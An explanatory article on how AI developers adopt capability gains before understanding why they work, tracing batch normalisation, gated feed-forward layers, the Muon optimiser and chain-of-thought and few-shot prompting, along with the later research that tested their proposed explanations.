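# Deploying AI Capability Gains Before Their Mechanism Is Understood

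## What counts as deploying a gain without knowing its mechanism?

AI developers often adopt a method because tests show that it works, and learn why it works only later or never. Jonathan Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, illustrates this practice with an example from outside AI, where it began earlier. The example is modafinil, a drug that helps people with narcolepsy and some other sleep disorders stay awake. US regulators approved it in 1998 as Provigil. The prescribing information, Cephalon's *PROVIGIL (modafinil) tablets, for oral use, C-IV* (2022), still contains the sentence "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown."

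A drug can win approval through trial and error. A company gives new substances to mice, moves on to people if the mice improve without obvious harm, and can win approval based on the trial results. Zittrain uses the term intellectual debt for what builds up when people rely on answers that work but that nobody can explain. Sometimes the explanation comes later. Chemists discovered aspirin in the late nineteenth century, and researchers explained how it works in the late twentieth. Zittrain does not think relying on unexplained answers is always a mistake, and thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because it lacked a theory. He worries more about intellectual debt that nobody tracks, and proposes a collective balance sheet to record where people take it on.

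Zittrain thinks intellectual debt compounds when unexplained things interact. A trial can measure the risk of one unexplained drug, but without a theory nobody can predict which drugs will react badly together, so somebody has to test the combinations. Ten drugs make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950, and the number of larger combinations grows exponentially. Zittrain expects the same problem in machine learning, where a computer finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, because one system's output increasingly becomes another's input. Intellectual debt can build up between systems that belong to different people, whereas technical debt, the later work that hasty software fixes create, usually has an owner who can do that work.

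His example of such a collision involves two booksellers and no machine learning. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen looked into a used genetics book whose lowest price on Amazon had passed $1.7 million. One seller always charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other reset its price every day to 1.27059 times the first's, so each round multiplied both prices by about 1.27. Eisen could work out both rules from the prices alone, which he could hardly have done for two neural networks. The case also shows a limit of the debt metaphor, because the prices kept rising even though each seller presumably understood its own rule.

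### How developers make and release a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers build a language model.

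In pretraining, developers feed the network an immense collection of text. A loss function measures how far its predictions miss, and a learning algorithm then changes the weights slightly so as to miss by less:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights toward lower loss. The learning rate sets how far they move at each step. Developers repeat this for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and end up with a base model that can continue almost any text.

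Post-training then shapes how the model behaves and what it is good at. Developers usually train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score reflects which answers people are likely to prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company mixes many such signals, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and popularity with users. The weight each signal gets affects how the finished model behaves.

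Performance can change after training ends. A prompt is the text a user or developer gives the model, and a better prompt can raise a score without changing the model's weights. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, can do the same. Developers also add other software around the model, such as web search and filters for harmful content.

Developers decide whether to release a model by testing it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the basic rule: measure the trained network on examples not used in training, accept it if it does well, and otherwise change the settings and train again. In 2025 OpenAI ran benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with fixed scoring, for maths, coding and chat. It also had experienced staff try out each new model, checked for dangerous answers,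 and ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and their ratings and habits were compared with those of people on the old one. The company then deploys the model by making it available to customers or to its own staff. For big launches OpenAI also publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. All of OpenAI's listed checks assess what the model does rather than the computation inside it.

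Good test results before release can be misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in real use. Such a gap can arise from distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which developers tested a system and those in which people use it.

### Gains, validation and mechanisms

A capability gain is a measured improvement in what an AI system can do, whether it comes from a new method, more training or a better prompt. Empirical validation is evidence from testing, such as benchmark or A/B test results, that something works, without an explanation of why it works.

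Mechanism is harder to define, and philosophers of science have offered many definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a widely accepted minimal one: a mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. In the greenhouse effect, for example, sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the Earth, the Earth gives off infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb that radiation and hold the heat in. The philosopher James Woodward adds that a description of a mechanism must let a reader see how the result would change if someone changed a part. The greenhouse account meets this condition because it predicts more warming from more carbon dioxide.

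*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly requires explanations of neural networks to be causal and open to refutation. In this sense, a mechanistic account is a tested description of the mechanism that predicts what happens when conditions or parts change. A developer deploys a gain without knowing its mechanism when it releases the gain based on empirical validation, without such an account.

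### Three questions that people confuse

"Why does it work?" can mean three things. The first is why a method works in general, such as why training on checkable answers improves many different models. The second is how one trained model produces a behaviour, such as adding two numbers. The third is why a model gave a particular answer, such as a strange reply to a user.

Different researchers pursue these questions. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues want a theory of training, which they compare to physics. They compare interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, to biology. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports a related distinction by the philosopher Boge between ignorance of how a network learns and ignorance of what it learns.

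A developer can answer one of the questions but not the others. The learning rate is an example. In ordinary set-ups, the best learning rate falls as developers widen a network, that is, put more neurons (its basic processing units) in each layer. A value that suits a small model therefore fails on a large one. Mathematical analysis of infinitely wide networks led researchers to a rule for adjusting the settings to the width, and under that rule the best rate stays nearly constant. Developers can then tune the rate on a cheap small model and use it on an expensive large one. Simon and colleagues note that the theory does not fully account for how well this works at realistic widths, but it does give a general reason why the method helps. It does not explain how the large model adds two numbers, or why it wrongly answered 112 when someone asked for 17 times 6.

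### Knowing the code and knowing the network

People can build a system without knowing how it works. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the training program from the network it produces. Students in a first machine-learning course often write the central training algorithm themselves. Anyone who has the finished network's file can look up every weight, but people generally cannot read off from those weights the rules by which the network turns inputs into outputs.

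No programmer wrote those rules. According to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), the network's algorithm develops during training. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, cites the philosopher Paul Humphreys's similar point that people design the hardware, software and architecture, while the computer constructs the internal representations. Knowing the training objective does not reveal much about the rules either, because many different internal procedures could earn the same reward for predicting the next token with less error.

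The training process is also poorly understood, although researchers can record every weight at every step. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," Simon and colleagues write, and they attribute the lack of a theory to complexity. Stein and Raidl trace the difficulty to three features of training: small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each update feeds back into the next, and the outcome depends sensitively on the training data. They suspect that some of the opacity will never go away, because networks could not learn as they do without these features.

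Simon and colleagues are more hopeful, even though they call present practice with large models "more alchemy than science", a familiar criticism since the researcher Ali Rahimi made it in 2017. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Simon and colleagues are looking for laws about coarse averages, such as a network's overall error, and do not expect a theory to describe everything. Such laws could hold even if nobody could ever predict how a single weight changes during training.

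### Degrees of understanding

Understanding comes in degrees. At the lowest, a developer knows only that a score went up. Ablation, which means removing components one at a time to see which one produces a result, goes a little further. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) ablated attention heads, the components that let a language model pick out the relevant parts of its input, in several small models, including SmolLM3. Using 2,000 arithmetic problems, they switched off each head in turn, kept the ten whose removal raised accuracy most, and tried every combination of up to three of those. They chose the best combination before testing it on 1,000 new problems. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5%.

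This small edit produced a large gain with very little explanation. Nguyen and colleagues point out that ablation does not reveal what the heads compute, or why training produced heads that the model does better without. They proved that in a much simpler model with two conflicting tasks, training can concentrate the conflict in one head, so that removing the head helps with one task and harms the other. They offer this as one possible explanation and do not claim to have found it in SmolLM3.

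Measuring the gain from each improvement separately can also give a wrong total. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates how much computing power various improvements in language-model training save. Multiplied together, the individual savings come to a factor of 21.7 over an older network design, but the improvements in combination saved a factor of only 7.9. They evidently overlap or interfere with one another, and the separate estimates cannot show how.

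Modafinil is an intermediate case. Cephalon reports that the drug did not promote wakefulness in mice engineered to lack the dopamine transporter, a protein that clears the signalling chemical dopamine from the gaps between nerve cells. This amounts to an ablation, and the transporter seems to be necessary for the effect. Haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, counteracts the wake-promoting effect of amphetamine, but in rats it did not counteract that of modafinil. Researchers therefore know one part that the effect depends on and that the drug does not simply work as amphetamine does, but the manufacturer still describes the mechanism as unknown.

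An account that predicts new cases goes further than any of these. The learning-rate theory comes close for a method, because it predicts which setting will suit a network that nobody has trained yet. The equivalent for a trained model would be a description of its parts that let a researcher predict how the model will handle an unfamiliar problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that researchers doing such work must also look outside the network, by choosing a behaviour to explain, intervening on the parts and observing how the behaviour changes. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues judged that this research was still largely qualitative.

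The differences matter for any mechanism-first norm, meaning a rule against deploying a gain until there is an adequate mechanistic account of it. The edit to SmolLM3 would pass if the developer only had to locate the gain, but ablation on arithmetic problems would not be enough if the developer had to predict how the edit affects the model's other abilities.

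## How did machine learning come to use methods before explaining them?

Machine-learning researchers have adopted many methods on test results alone, but one of the best-studied cases came with an explanation. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) described a way to train image-recognition networks much faster and proposed an explanation for why it worked. Developers adopted the method almost at once. Three years later, other researchers tested the explanation and found strong evidence against it.

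### Batch normalisation

Developers usually train a network on small batches of examples and update the weights once per batch. For each image in a batch, each neuron produces a number, its activation. Batch normalisation takes one neuron's activations x₁, …, xₘ across a batch of m images and rescales them:

mean = (x₁ + … + xₘ) / m

variance = average of (xᵢ − mean)²

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(variance + ε)

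yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The third line gives the activations a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. During training, the network learns γ and β, which let it undo the rescaling where that helps. The results, yᵢ, go to the rest of the network.

Suppose a neuron's activations for three images are 10, 20 and 30. The normalised values are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and they stay the same if an update to earlier layers moves the activations to 110, 120 and 130. After training, the network may have to handle a single image, so fixed averages from the training data replace the batch's own mean and variance.

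Ioffe and Szegedy argued that this steadiness speeds up learning. Each layer works on the output of the layer before it, and every update changes all the layers at once, so a late layer has to keep adjusting as the typical size and spread of its inputs change. They called this change internal covariate shift. They also noted that some networks pass activations through an S-shaped function that is nearly flat at both ends. If the inputs drift into the flat parts, the gradient almost vanishes and the layer learns very slowly.

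Batch normalisation let one of the best image classifiers of the time reach the same accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. A group of networks using the method then got a 4.8% error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, which was better than human raters. According to *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), notes on a talk by Ioffe, the method first cut training time from thirty days to fifteen, then to three with the higher learning rates it allowed. Within a year, it was among the most widely used components of deep learning, according to IEEE's *Batch normalization*.

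### The dispute of 2017

In 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and his co-author Ben Recht won an award for lasting influence at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi called machine learning alchemy and gave batch normalisation as one example. "It works amazingly well," he said. "But we know almost nothing about it." He asked whether the audience would like to see evidence that the method reduces internal covariate shift, or to know what internal covariate shift is (quoted in Grosse, 2021, *Adaptive Gradient Methods, Normalization, and Weight Decay*).

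Rahimi had no objection in principle to using unexplained techniques, and pointed out that he had flown to the conference in an aeroplane he only vaguely understood. He was worried about what people were building on such techniques. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* reports that his examples included systems that govern healthcare and shape public debate. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* notes that he thought alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services.

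Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that a demand for theory favours methods that are easy to analyse over methods that work. Nobody could prove that training a neural network would reach the lowest possible loss, because the loss can have many separate valleys. Rival methods had only one valley, so training was guaranteed to reach the lowest point. LeCun says this led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked. He listed random features, the subject of Rahimi's prize-winning paper, among the theoretically safer methods.

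LeCun also argued that the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the telescope before optics because theorists rarely study a complicated phenomenon until it has practical importance. If that is right, holding a method back until there is a theory could delay the theory too. His account of the lost decade is weaker evidence, because he was a leading developer of neural networks and he does not separate the lack of theory from other possible causes, such as slow computers and small datasets.

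In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded that alchemical approaches speed the field up, and added that "math for math's sake won't help". He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems. Researchers talked about models as a whole, so newcomers could not learn what each part did, and the knowledge stayed with the few people who had run the most experiments. In 2018 he and several colleagues proposed remedies, including ablations of new algorithms and basic sanity tests on their results.

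LeCun liked the idea of simple theorems but doubted that they would always exist. He compared neural networks to three bodies moving under gravity, for which physicists have no general formula. Neither man proposed withholding working methods until someone had explained them. They disagreed about how much the field should worry about using unexplained methods, and about whether explanations simple enough to teach existed.

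### Testing the explanation

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, ran the kind of simple experiment that Rahimi wanted. They trained three versions of a standard network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures: one plain, one with batch normalisation, and one with batch normalisation followed by random noise. The mean and spread of the noise changed at every step, so the later layers received less stable inputs than those in the plain network. If batch normalisation helped by steadying the inputs, the noise should have removed the benefit. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the plain one.

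The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all, so shifting inputs can do harm. Batch normalisation evidently helps a network cope with unstable inputs, but it can speed up training without stabilising them.

Santurkar and colleagues also measured the shift directly. They computed each layer's gradient before and after updating the layers below it, and used the difference to measure how much the layer's task had moved. Networks with batch normalisation shifted about as much as plain ones, and sometimes more. The contrast was greatest in a simplified 25-layer network, where the plain version hardly shifted and the normalised version shifted a great deal. The normalised version still trained far better.

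Santurkar and colleagues instead found that batch normalisation smooths the loss landscape, in which each possible setting of the weights is a point and the loss is its height. The gradient is reliable only near the current point, so on rough ground a long step that starts downhill can still end up higher. On smoother ground the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance, so developers can take larger steps. By the researchers' measure, batch normalisation made gradients nearly a hundred times more predictable early in training. Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, likewise concluded that the method speeds up training mainly by allowing larger learning rates.

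The smoothness explanation also soon met an objection. Suppose a network has one weight w and its loss is aw²/2, where a is the curvature. The gradient is aw, so an update with learning rate η multiplies w by (1 − ηa). The weight approaches the minimum only if a is less than 2/η. Above that value, each step overshoots by more than the last. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that in real networks, with or without batch normalisation, the steepest curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, and then stays there.

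Santurkar and colleagues' measurements fit this finding. They used a learning rate of 0.1, for which 2/η is 20, and their measure of roughness was around 20 for both networks. In another test the landscape looked smoother with batch normalisation, but they had measured it 30 times further away than a training step reached, and the difference disappeared at the true step size. The 2021 experiments therefore gave no evidence that batch normalisation smooths the path training takes, although smoothness further out might explain why it allows larger steps. The normalised network also learned faster at the same learning rate, so larger steps cannot be the whole explanation. These experiments mostly used small networks and computed each gradient from the whole training set, which developers of large models do not do.

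Grosse thinks the 2015 batch normalisation paper was closer to the truth than its critics say. When a layer's inputs have an average far from zero, the loss should curve much more steeply in a few directions than in the rest. The learning rate has to be small enough for the steep directions, so progress in the others is slow. Later studies did find a few such directions, and one found that they disappeared with batch normalisation. Grosse thinks the method has several effects, whose importance depends on the network and the task, so there is no single answer to why it helps.

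*Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) reports that there is still no consensus on why batch normalisation works. Two recent textbooks, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), still present internal covariate shift as the problem it solves. Ioffe and Szegedy received the International Conference on Machine Learning's Test of Time award in 2025.

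Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use a related method called layer normalisation, but other researchers have found ways to do without it. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) observed that these layers bend their inputs into an S-shaped curve. Replacing them with a simple S-shaped function, tanh(αx), which needs no means or variances, gave equal or better results. Knowing what the layers did to their inputs was enough to replace them, even though there was no agreed theory of why that helped.

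### Gated units

A transformer contains feed-forward layers, which process each token's internal representation separately. In the original design, such a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix:

output = max(xW₁, 0)W₂

The step that sets negative values to zero is an activation function called ReLU. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried a gated design with a third matrix:

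output = (f(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

Here f is an activation function and ⊗ multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair, so that one list can turn the other's values up or down. Shazeer made the gated layers a third narrower, so that both designs had the same number of weights and needed the same amount of computation. He then measured how badly each one predicted missing pieces of text. Lower numbers are better:

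| Activation function | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |
| None | not tested | 1.648 |

These results work as an ablation. Changing the activation function alone did not help, but adding a gate helped with all three functions, and a gate with no activation function beat every ungated design. The gain therefore comes mostly from multiplying the two lists. Shazeer did not try to explain why this works, writing "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

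The design held up in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), which compared many proposed changes to the transformer in a single set-up. The plain version finished with a loss of 1.865, and SwiGLU, the gated version with Swish, reached a lower loss of 1.806. In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), Lyu, Xu and colleagues write that SwiGLU has since become the default feed-forward layer in large language models, but that the reasons for its advantage are unclear.

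Lyu and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In the simplified setting they study, the speed of training depends on a condition number, κ, which measures how unevenly the network learns in different directions. After t steps, the loss is at most

(1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × starting loss

This limit falls by 1% per step when κ is 100 and by 10% when κ is 10. Lyu and colleagues show that gating speeds up training by reducing κ from roughly n/d to roughly n/d², where n is the number of training examples and d is how many numbers each example contains. In experiments that included GPT-2, an early language model, gating did little to narrow the gap between performance on training data and on new data, so its main benefit seems to be speed. The mathematics covers very wide two-layer networks with random inputs, which are far simpler than a modern language model.

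### Muon

A more recent example is Muon, an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights). Adam, published in 2014, was the standard optimiser for about a decade. It treats a network's weights as one long list of numbers, while Muon uses the fact that most of them form matrices. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reported early results that included training a small GPT-2 model 1.35 times faster than the previous record.

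At each step, Muon combines the new gradient G with earlier ones, splits the result into separate directions, and gives every direction the same strength:

Mₜ = μMₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

Mₜ = UΣVᵀ

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − ηUVᵀ

μ sets how much the earlier gradients count. U and V contain the directions, and Σ contains their strengths. If three directions have strengths of 100, 10 and 1, an ordinary update mostly follows the first, whereas Muon moves equally far in all three. In practice, Muon uses a fast approximation. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) notes that this approximation does not fully equalise the weakest directions.

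*Isotropic Curvature Model for Understanding Deep Learning Optimization* (2025) reports that many researchers were sceptical of Muon at first, partly because it is harder than Adam to spread over many chips. Less than a year after Muon's release, though, large developers were making it their usual choice for language models. The Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 were all trained with it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says DeepSeek chose it for most of the model because training was faster and more stable. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* cites a result that Muon is twice as compute-efficient as AdamW, the usual version of Adam.

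Researchers have proposed several explanations for why Muon works. The most common, according to *Spectral Allocation* (2026), is that Muon takes the best possible step within a limit on how much an update can stretch any input. This calculation ignores the curvature of the loss, which *Spectral Allocation* considers more important for speed. It argues that Muon makes better use of the many weaker directions in an update, and cites an ablation in which removing the weakest ones made Muon markedly worse. Other researchers think giving every direction equal strength helps the network learn rare patterns that common ones would otherwise drown out. These explanations could all be partly right.

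*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) suggests that Muon has a similar effect to residual connections, which are shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. If so, an explanation of why residual connections work would also explain why Muon works.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about the size of the gain. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Muon that only partly equalise the strengths, with and without Adam's way of scaling updates. They found that Muon stabilises training but does not consistently beat Adam, and they think its mechanism is not yet understood well enough (*Delving into Muon and Beyond*).

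Even an incomplete theory has helped developers choose which changes to test. One interpretation of Muon is that it rescales the gradient to suit each weight matrix. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) points out that, under this interpretation, ordinary Muon applies one rescaling to all of a layer's attention heads. DeepSeek tested giving each head its own rescaling and kept the change because it worked better. The developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 found the same advantage.

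### What did the missing explanations cost?

One problem with using methods before explaining them is that researchers can misjudge why they work. For three years, most researchers attributed the success of batch normalisation to a reduction in internal covariate shift, which it may not reduce at all. Researchers can also credit a new method for a gain that had another source. *Show Your Work* (2019) notes that some improvements came purely from more careful tuning of settings such as the learning rate, and that some supposedly superior methods were no better than their rivals. An ablation with equal tuning would catch many such errors without requiring a theory.

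Another problem is that a gain in one set-up sometimes does not carry over to another. In the 2021 comparison of transformer changes, a redesign called the Evolved Transformer finished with a loss of 1.890, slightly worse than the plain version. ELU, another activation function, was worse, at 1.942. SwiGLU transferred well although nobody could explain it, so the lack of an explanation was a poorer guide to which changes would transfer than repeating the tests in a common set-up.

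Experiments wasted for lack of a theory are harder to count. Santurkar and colleagues noted in 2018 that researchers had produced several alternatives to batch normalisation without getting any closer to understanding it. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) studied what makes a function able to replace normalisation, but still needed a large-scale search to find one that beat tanh. A good theory might have saved much of that work, although the experiments also showed researchers what a theory has to explain.

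Developers who held off on batch normalisation until researchers agreed on how it works would have gone without it for at least ten years. In Ioffe and Szegedy's main test, a network without it needed 14 times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy. *Introduction to Computer Vision* also credits the method with helping image networks grow beyond 50 layers, when earlier designs had struggled past about 20. If the reported doubling in efficiency is right, a developer who waited for an agreed theory of Muon would need twice the computing power to train the same language model.

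A mechanism-first norm might also have led to the wrong choice. If it had required only a plausible explanation, it would have allowed batch normalisation in 2015 and blocked SwiGLU in 2020, for which Shazeer admitted he had no explanation. To do better, the norm would have had to require a test of the explanation. This would have been easy for batch normalisation, since the noise experiment needed only a standard network and a dataset of small images.

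## Why do prompting tricks work, and do they last?

Prompting tricks are easier to test than training methods because anyone can change a few words of a prompt without retraining the model. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, describes language models as "being cajoled, not programmed" and notes that small details of a prompt can matter a great deal for no obvious reason. Asking a model to write out its reasoning is the best-known trick and the best explained, but researchers found the explanation later, and it covers only part of the gain.

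### Chain-of-thought prompting

A language model can often pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt. For arithmetic, these examples usually gave only a question and its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) also wrote out the reasoning. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The solution first shows that the cans hold 6 balls, then adds 5 and 6 to get 11. Eight such examples more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The method helped only models with around 100 billion weights. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than they had with answer-only examples.

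Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that the examples were not essential. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then fed that reasoning back with a request for the final answer. They tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on GSM8K and on MultiArith, a set of easier word problems that still take several steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

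| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples with bare answers | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |

The phrase made little difference on two sets of simpler sums and did not help with commonsense questions. Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly worse than no phrase. Phrases helped only if they encouraged reasoning, and the scores for those phrases ranged from 45.7% to 78.7%.

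Wei and colleagues tested three explanations for why writing out reasoning helps. Asking for the equation alone hardly helped on GSM8K, although it did help on problems with one or two steps, so writing down the right equation doesn't fully explain the gain. A row of dots as long as the equation did no better than an ordinary prompt, which suggests that the gain doesn't come just from the extra computation a longer answer allows. Reasoning written after the answer did not help either, which suggests that it does more than help the model draw on what it learned in training. The written steps evidently have to contain something useful and come before the answer.

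### Phrases found by automatic search

In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used language models to search for better prompting phrases. They showed a model up to 20 earlier phrases with their scores and asked for one that would score higher. The model proposed eight phrases per round, and the researchers tested each on about 260 GSM8K problems before adding it to the list. The 107th round produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With this phrase, Google's PaLM 2-L solved 80.2% of the test problems, compared with 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% with no phrase.

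There is little reason to look for a psychological explanation of the deep-breath prompt's score in the way deep breaths calm people, because "Break this down." scored 79.9%, a difference of about four problems out of 1,319. Other results are harder to explain. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines it with Kojima and colleagues' phrase, scored only 49.4%.

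The best phrases also helped on two other maths tests, but phrases did not always rank the same on different models. On PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step" scored 13 points higher than a wordier version that included "to be sure we have the right answer". On text-bison, another Google model, the shorter phrase scored about one point lower.

### What do examples teach a model?

Solved examples in a prompt can help a model even when their labels are random. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested the obvious explanation for why examples help, which is that the model learns from them which answer goes with which question. They gave the examples random labels, so an enthusiastic film review might be labelled "negative". They used 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions and six language models, each with two ways of choosing an answer.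 With 16 examples in the prompt, random labels usually lowered scores by no more than 5 points, and the models still did much better than with no examples.

Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When models predicted the label directly, replacing the real labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model what kind of text to expect, which answers are possible and how to format them. The model presumably already learned what "negative" means from its training text.

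This conclusion does not hold for every model. When every label was wrong, the classification score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, fell by nearly 10 points. Researchers later used a stricter test that swaps the labels consistently, so a model that follows the examples should score below chance against the correct labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that the ability to follow swapped labels grows with model size. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched the swapped labels on film reviews about half the time, which is no better than guessing between two answers. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), training models to follow instructions weakened the ability to follow swapped labels, and training them on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored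 it.

Part of this behaviour now has a mechanistic explanation. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao (2026) studied how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights classify sentences using arbitrary labels. Some attention heads in the upper layers compare the new sentence's class with those of the examples and copy the matching label. Gao tested this by switching heads off and copying internal values between runs on nearly identical prompts. When Gao changed the new sentence's class, about 60% of the effect on the answer passed through these heads.

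When the labels were meaningful words, the same kinds of heads carried the influence of the examples, while the influence of the words' meanings came from elsewhere in the network. If larger models work similarly, this would help explain Min and colleagues' result, because random labels would disrupt the influence of the examples but not that of the words' meanings.

### How written steps can help

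A transformer's depth, meaning its number of layers, partly explains why written reasoning works. A transformer can process many tokens at once within a layer, but each layer needs the output of the one before. Depth therefore limits how many operations the model can do in sequence before it produces its next token. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue from there.

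Suppose five cups stand in the order A B C D E. The model gets a list of moves, each of which either swaps the first two cups or moves the last cup to the front. If the list is swap, move, swap, the cups go through these arrangements:

A B C D E → B A C D E → E B A C D → B E A C D

A model that writes down the arrangement after each move only has to make one move at a time, however long the list is. If it answers at once, it has to combine all the moves within its layers. It could combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which would take three rounds for eight moves and ten rounds for 1,024. The number of rounds grows with the list, but the number of layers is fixed.

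Counting the steps would not be enough, because their order matters. The same three steps in the order swap, swap, move give a different result, E A B C D. Tracking a coin that someone keeps turning over is easier, because the model only has to compute whether the number of turns is odd or even.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses transformers with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of digits for each internal value. It shows that such a transformer cannot solve the cup problem for lists of every length if it must answer immediately. If it first writes T steps, then for any computation that takes T simple logic gates, some setting of its weights can carry it out, provided its internal representations grow slowly with the length of the input.

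Suppose instead that the number of digits also grows slowly with the input. A transformer that answers at once can then solve only problems in a larger class called TC⁰. Most specialists expect the cup problem to lie outside this class too, but proving it would require a major advance. In June 2026, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* described proving strong limits on TC⁰ as a central open problem.

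The number of written steps also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) reports that a chain adds little power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds real power if it grows in proportion to the input. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a simple argument about short chains. If the model writes with two symbols and the input has n tokens, there are only n possible chains of log₂ n symbols. For an input of 1,024 tokens, that is 1,024 possible chains of 10 symbols each, which a wide circuit could check all at once. A chain of 1,024 symbols has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible forms, far too many to check this way. The argument does not establish exactly how long a chain must be to add power.

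Li and colleagues also trained transformers on such problems. To track rearrangements like those of the cups, the models needed only a few layers when they wrote out steps, but many layers when they didn't, and some failed even then. One layer could solve the coin problem without written steps, as the theory predicts. The theory also fits Wei and colleagues' experiment with dots, since a row of dots does not record an intermediate result.

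These proofs show what a transformer could compute with suitable weights. They do not show that training will find those weights, or which phrase will get a model to use them. They also cannot explain the whole gain. One of Kojima and colleagues' tests described a coin that four people might each turn over, a problem that a very shallow network could solve. Yet GPT-3 got 53.8% right, close to chance, when asked directly for the answer, and 87.8% when it reasoned first. Written steps must therefore also help in some way besides getting around the limit on depth.

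Correct steps do not always help either. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) reports that giving a model a correct first step reliably helped in only six of twelve problems. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which examples with incorrect reasoning still improved a model's answers.

### Politeness, threats and expert roles

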